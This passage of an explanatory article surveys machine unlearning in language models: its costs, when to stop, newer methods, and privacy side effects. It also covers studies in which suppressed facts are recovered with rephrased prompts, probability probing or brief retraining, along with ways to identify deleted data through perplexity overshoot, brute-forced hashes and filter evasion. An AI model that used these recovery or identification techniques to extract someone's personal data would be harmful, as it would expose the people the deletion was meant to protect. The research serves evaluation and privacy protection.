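where λ sets how strongly to protect other abilities. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, show how much such a term can matter, although their method deletes weights instead of reversing the training. They planted a trigger in the training data of a tiny model that continued number sequences, and the model reproduced the planted behaviour 99.5% of the time. Deleting the weights most responsible cut that to 1.1%, but accuracy on ordinary sequences fell from 97.0% to 61.6%. When they added a penalty for choosing weights that other sequences needed, the planted behaviour disappeared and accuracy stayed at 96.8%. In a small language model, the same improvement removed the trigger but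 still raised perplexity on unseen text from 63 to 72.

Jang and colleagues had no such term in 2022. They took easily extracted passages of 200 tokens from the Pile and made GPT-Neo models forget 32 at a time. They tracked how often the correct token ranked first, and stopped once this and a measure of extractable text had both fallen to the average for unseen text. These are the results, in percent except for dialogue, which has its own score:

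| Parameters | Correct token first, before | After | Unseen text | Average on nine tasks | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 77.4 | 27.4 | 29.9 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 92.2 | 30.4 | 33.3 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 93.4 | 31.0 | 34.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The smallest model lost most of its ability to hold a conversation, while the largest lost little. The procedure also took very little compute. For the largest model, it needed about 11 passes over 32 sequences, or roughly 69,000 tokens, whereas pre-training uses hundreds of billions. Jang and colleagues estimated that it took 3.5 million times less compute than retraining.

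Unlearning 128 passages at once damaged models of every size, but unlearning them in four rounds of 32 did almost no harm. The damage also depended on the type of text. After the same amount of unlearning on eight passages, the mid-sized model's average task score fell by 0.4 points for Enron emails and 4.5 points for patent backgrounds. The small drop for emails is encouraging for removing private email, but a large company might receive requests to remove far more than 128 passages.

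### When to stop

Gradient ascent never stops by itself, so the developer has to decide when the text counts as forgotten. The developer can stop when the model's perplexity on the text has risen to its perplexity on comparable unseen text, such as the matched controls in a test for memorisation.

Suppose a fifty-token passage containing someone's contact details has a perplexity of 1.02, and similar passages that the model has never seen score between 6 and 11. If unlearning raises the passage's perplexity only to 1.5, random sampling will almost never produce it, but greedy decoding may still do so. At around 8, the passage looks like the unseen ones. If unlearning raises the perplexity to 500, the passage stands out again because it is much less probable than the unseen ones.

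That overshoot can itself reveal what was deleted. Someone who wants to know which of 5,000 local phone numbers a company has deleted could put each one into the same sentence, score them all and look for those with the highest perplexity. A test for forgetting therefore has to check for perplexity that is too high as well as too low.

Jang and colleagues count a passage as forgotten once its scores are at or below the average for unseen text, so their rule sets no lower limit. Their measure of extractable text had fallen to a third of the unseen level or less by the time their other measure reached its target. In one of their examples, the 1.3-billion-parameter model recited a publisher's list of office addresses before unlearning. Afterwards it produced a few lines correctly and then wrote broken sentences about "levels". A model that had never seen the page would more likely have invented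 plausible addresses.

Their target was also the average perplexity for a broad mix of unseen text. A list of addresses has a layout that any good model can predict, so even a model that never saw the list may have a perplexity on it well below that average. In that case, a developer who aims for the average will raise the perplexity too far.

Averaging over the whole passage can also hide digits that are still memorised. Suppose a passage has 40 tokens of ordinary wording and ten digits. If unlearning raises the average loss on the wording to 2.57 per token but leaves each digit with a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the passage is about 8, which meets the target. Yet anyone who supplies the wording will get all ten digits about one time in three. This is a realistic risk because the reversed training update is weakest on the tokens that the model has memorised best. The developer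 should score the digits separately and compare them with other numbers in the same format.

### Newer methods

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve methods into three families. Methods in the first family still lower the probability of the unwanted text, but limit how hard they push it down. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), for instance, compares the model with its original version and makes smaller updates once the text has become much less likely than it was. The second family scrambles the model's internal representation of the text so that later layers can't use it. The third trains the model to refuse.

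*删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026), an article in China Science Daily, describes how a method from Hefei University of Technology can protect the other abilities of models that read both text and images during refusal training. The researchers first train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about certain people. They then compute a separate update from knowledge that the model should keep, discard the parts of the refusal update that conflict with it most, and merge the rest into the model. A model trained with an older method would score very well on a test that counted only disclosed facts, but the article reports that it answered a question about a person's city by repeating one word, and gave the same word when asked about the hair colour in a photograph.

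Exact wording seems easier to remove than knowledge. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) compares several unlearning methods with a retrained model on a set of news articles. Its method, PINT, reached the retrained model's low level of verbatim reproduction while keeping 91% of the original model's usefulness. No method could reduce the ability to answer questions about the articles to the retrained model's level while keeping more than two thirds of that usefulness. The verbatim result is the relevant one for a memorised phone number, but a medical history can do harm even when paraphrased.

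Developers could also avoid storing facts in the parameters. *Co-LMLM* (2026) presents a model that looks facts up in an external memory, where an operator can delete an entry without changing the weights. In a test with invented people, the model after deletion was statistically indistinguishable from one that had never had the entries, and it was no less useful. However, the model must be built this way from the start, and deleting an entry does not remove a fact that the weights have also memorised.

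### Recovering "forgotten" facts

A model may stop giving an answer but still retain it. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested this with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the full set and then applied six unlearning methods. Two methods only changed the prompt and did poorly on the standard measures, so the researchers used only the four that changed the weights when they tested whether the answers could be recovered.

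For that test, each method had to remove two of the 200 authors, or 40 questions. A second language model rewrote every question in eight styles, including direct questions, role play and multiple choice, and revised prompts that failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a recovery. The table also gives Forget Quality, the usual score for this dataset. It tests whether the model's behaviour differs from that of a model never trained on the two authors, and values near 1 mean the test found no difference.

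| Method | Forget Quality | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

*AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026), Microsoft Research's announcement of the study, describes this as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. Direct questions were enough to recover 77.5% to 82.5% of the answers.

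Despite these figures, the models may have kept fewer than three quarters of the facts. The figures use the model before unlearning as the baseline, but a model that had never seen the two authors would be a better one, because some answers are easy to guess. In the paper's main example, a prompt recovers Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which a model could guess from the name. The judge's scores also closely followed how much wording an answer shared with the correct one, and a wrong answer can share most of that wording by restating the question. When a person checked ten of the judge's decisions, three were wrong, and in two of those the judge had counted an incorrect answer as a recovery. The real recovery rate may therefore be well below 84.3%.

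The study gives a stronger reason to distrust Forget Quality, which is a p-value. A high p-value from 40 questions may only mean that there were too few questions to detect a difference. One of the prompt-based methods scored 0.405 with 40 questions, 0.088 with 200 and 0.006 with 400. Gupta and colleagues read this as the method failing on larger sets, but a difference of constant size would produce the same pattern, because more questions make it easier to detect.

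Perplexity can reveal some of the knowledge that a model no longer shows in its answers. Anthropic studied 23 models that had undergone unlearning to remove knowledge useful for hacking. Some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to choose among answers labelled A to D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the full text of the answers. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research by 新智元, explains that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first for most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 internal units to their earlier state returned some of the suppressed answers to first place, which would be hard to explain if the knowledge had gone.

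Ordinary forgetting can leave similar traces. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examines facts that a model could no longer state after learning others. These facts had kept about 69% of the log-probability they gained when the model first learned them. For example, if learning had lowered a statement's perplexity from 20 to 1.5, forgetting would raise it only to about 3.4.

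Removing a fact from a model leaves behind other facts from which it could be inferred. If the model is made to forget where someone lives, its training may still let it name the person's employer and their children's school. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) finds that related facts can support such an inference even if the model's confidence in them is low. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that, for five unlearning methods, questions that need several steps of reasoning often recovered more of the removed information than simple ones.

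However, recovery tests can wrongly suggest either that a model has forgotten something or that it still remembers it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that many of these tests put new information into the model, so nobody can tell whether the model retained the answer or learned it from the test. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar argument against one method that optimises the model's input. The same weakness affected the prompt search that produced a basketball player's remark from a model trained before the remark was made.

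A low recovery rate does not prove that unlearning worked. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) briefly retrained unlearned models to measure how much came back. Almost nothing came back in models that unlearning had barely changed, because they had lost nothing. On one Llama model, little came back after three methods that had wrecked the model.

One way to test whether a model has forgotten facts or only suppressed them is to retrain it on some of those facts, then ask about others that can't be inferred from them. 新智元 mentions a 2024 experiment of this kind in which accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. It would also help to run the same procedure on a model that had never seen the data, since anything that model "recovers" must come from guesswork or the test itself. No standard test yet reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting, as *LLM Unlearning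 for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes in a survey of the field.

### When removing one person exposes another

Unlearning can also affect people who did not request it. Borkar and colleagues found that removing some people's information could make other people's extractable. They removed it by retraining the model, so flaws in an approximate unlearning method cannot explain the result. Their main experiments used the largest GPT-2, further trained on text containing email addresses from the Enron collection. Each address occurred exactly once, and the researchers searched for them in the model's responses to 25,000 prompts.

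A related experiment suggests why people's details are not independent. Some addresses became extractable only long after the model had seen them, while it was training on other text. The researchers found 177 such cases, removed the later text that contained matching names, and repeated that stretch of training. All but ten of the addresses stopped appearing. So one person's address can help a model recall that of someone with a similar name. Removing a person's details may work differently, perhaps by making another John the model's first choice after the prompt "john", but that is a guess.

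What a model memorises also depends partly on chance. If it is retrained with its data in a different order, it will memorise somewhat different text, whatever the developer has deleted, so Borkar and colleagues ran their experiments five times. A developer who retrains once and finds a new address in the output cannot tell whether the deletion caused it, but the person whose address it is loses privacy either way.

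Deletion can also make the deleted data easier to identify. Borkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which unlearning made membership inference more accurate. Someone who has the model from before and after the deletion can score candidate texts under both versions and see which texts rose most in perplexity. The earlier version is easy to get if the developer published the weights, because old copies remain available.

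### Removal, suppression and partial protection

Bogen and colleagues argue that people expect too much of unlearning because the word covers two different goals: removal, which eliminates the effect of particular training data on the parameters, and suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. Most unlearning methods for language models only suppress outputs, so they would not satisfy a law that required removal. Even removal does not guarantee that the model will never produce something similar to the removed data.

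Bogen and colleagues also point out that controlling a model does not control what people do with its answers, and that changes aimed at one piece of information tend to affect others. RC Trust's *When language models remember too much* reports a similar warning from the computer scientist Ivan Habernal, who said in October 2026 that unlearning can work but may change a model's behaviour in other ways, including aspects of its safety. Bogen and colleagues conclude that regulators should ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts rather than expect perfect results.

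There is still a fair case for unlearning as a way to reduce risk. If it raises the perplexity of a fifty-token passage from 1.02 to 3, and no single token remains easy to guess, someone who could have sampled the passage in a few attempts now has practically no chance of doing so. A specialist with access to the weights might still recover it, but an ordinary chatbot user would not. The developer can unlearn a passage within days of a request and leave it out of the next model's training data. Sakarvadia and colleagues found the best unlearning methods faster and more effective than attempts to prevent memorisation during training, although most of their comparisons used very small models.

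Overstating how much a model has forgotten is dangerous. A person who hears that a company has deleted their address from its model may stop taking precautions, and a company that believes the address is gone may publish the weights.

### Output filters

A filter checks the model's text before the user sees it and leaves the model itself unchanged. An operator can add a phone number to the filter's list immediately, without retraining the model or harming its other abilities. The filter will also catch a number that the model guessed, which unlearning is not meant to prevent. This kind of suppression has a legal precedent. Bogen and colleagues describe a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain links from search results in member states, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information.

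Filters work best on strings with a fixed form, and even then a model can write the digits as words or put them in a different order. Descriptions of an illness or a divorce have no fixed form, so a filter would need another model to recognise their meaning, and that model will make mistakes. A broad rule would block harmless answers about other people. If the service visibly refuses to print a particular number, the refusal can also confirm that the number is on the list.

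Another problem with the list is that the company must keep the information that the person asked it to delete. It could store a scrambled version of each number, known as a hash, and compare hashes instead of numbers. But there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, so anyone who obtained a list of ordinary hashes could compute the hash of every possible number and find the matches.

None of this protects a model whose weights are public. Anyone who downloads it can run it without the filter.
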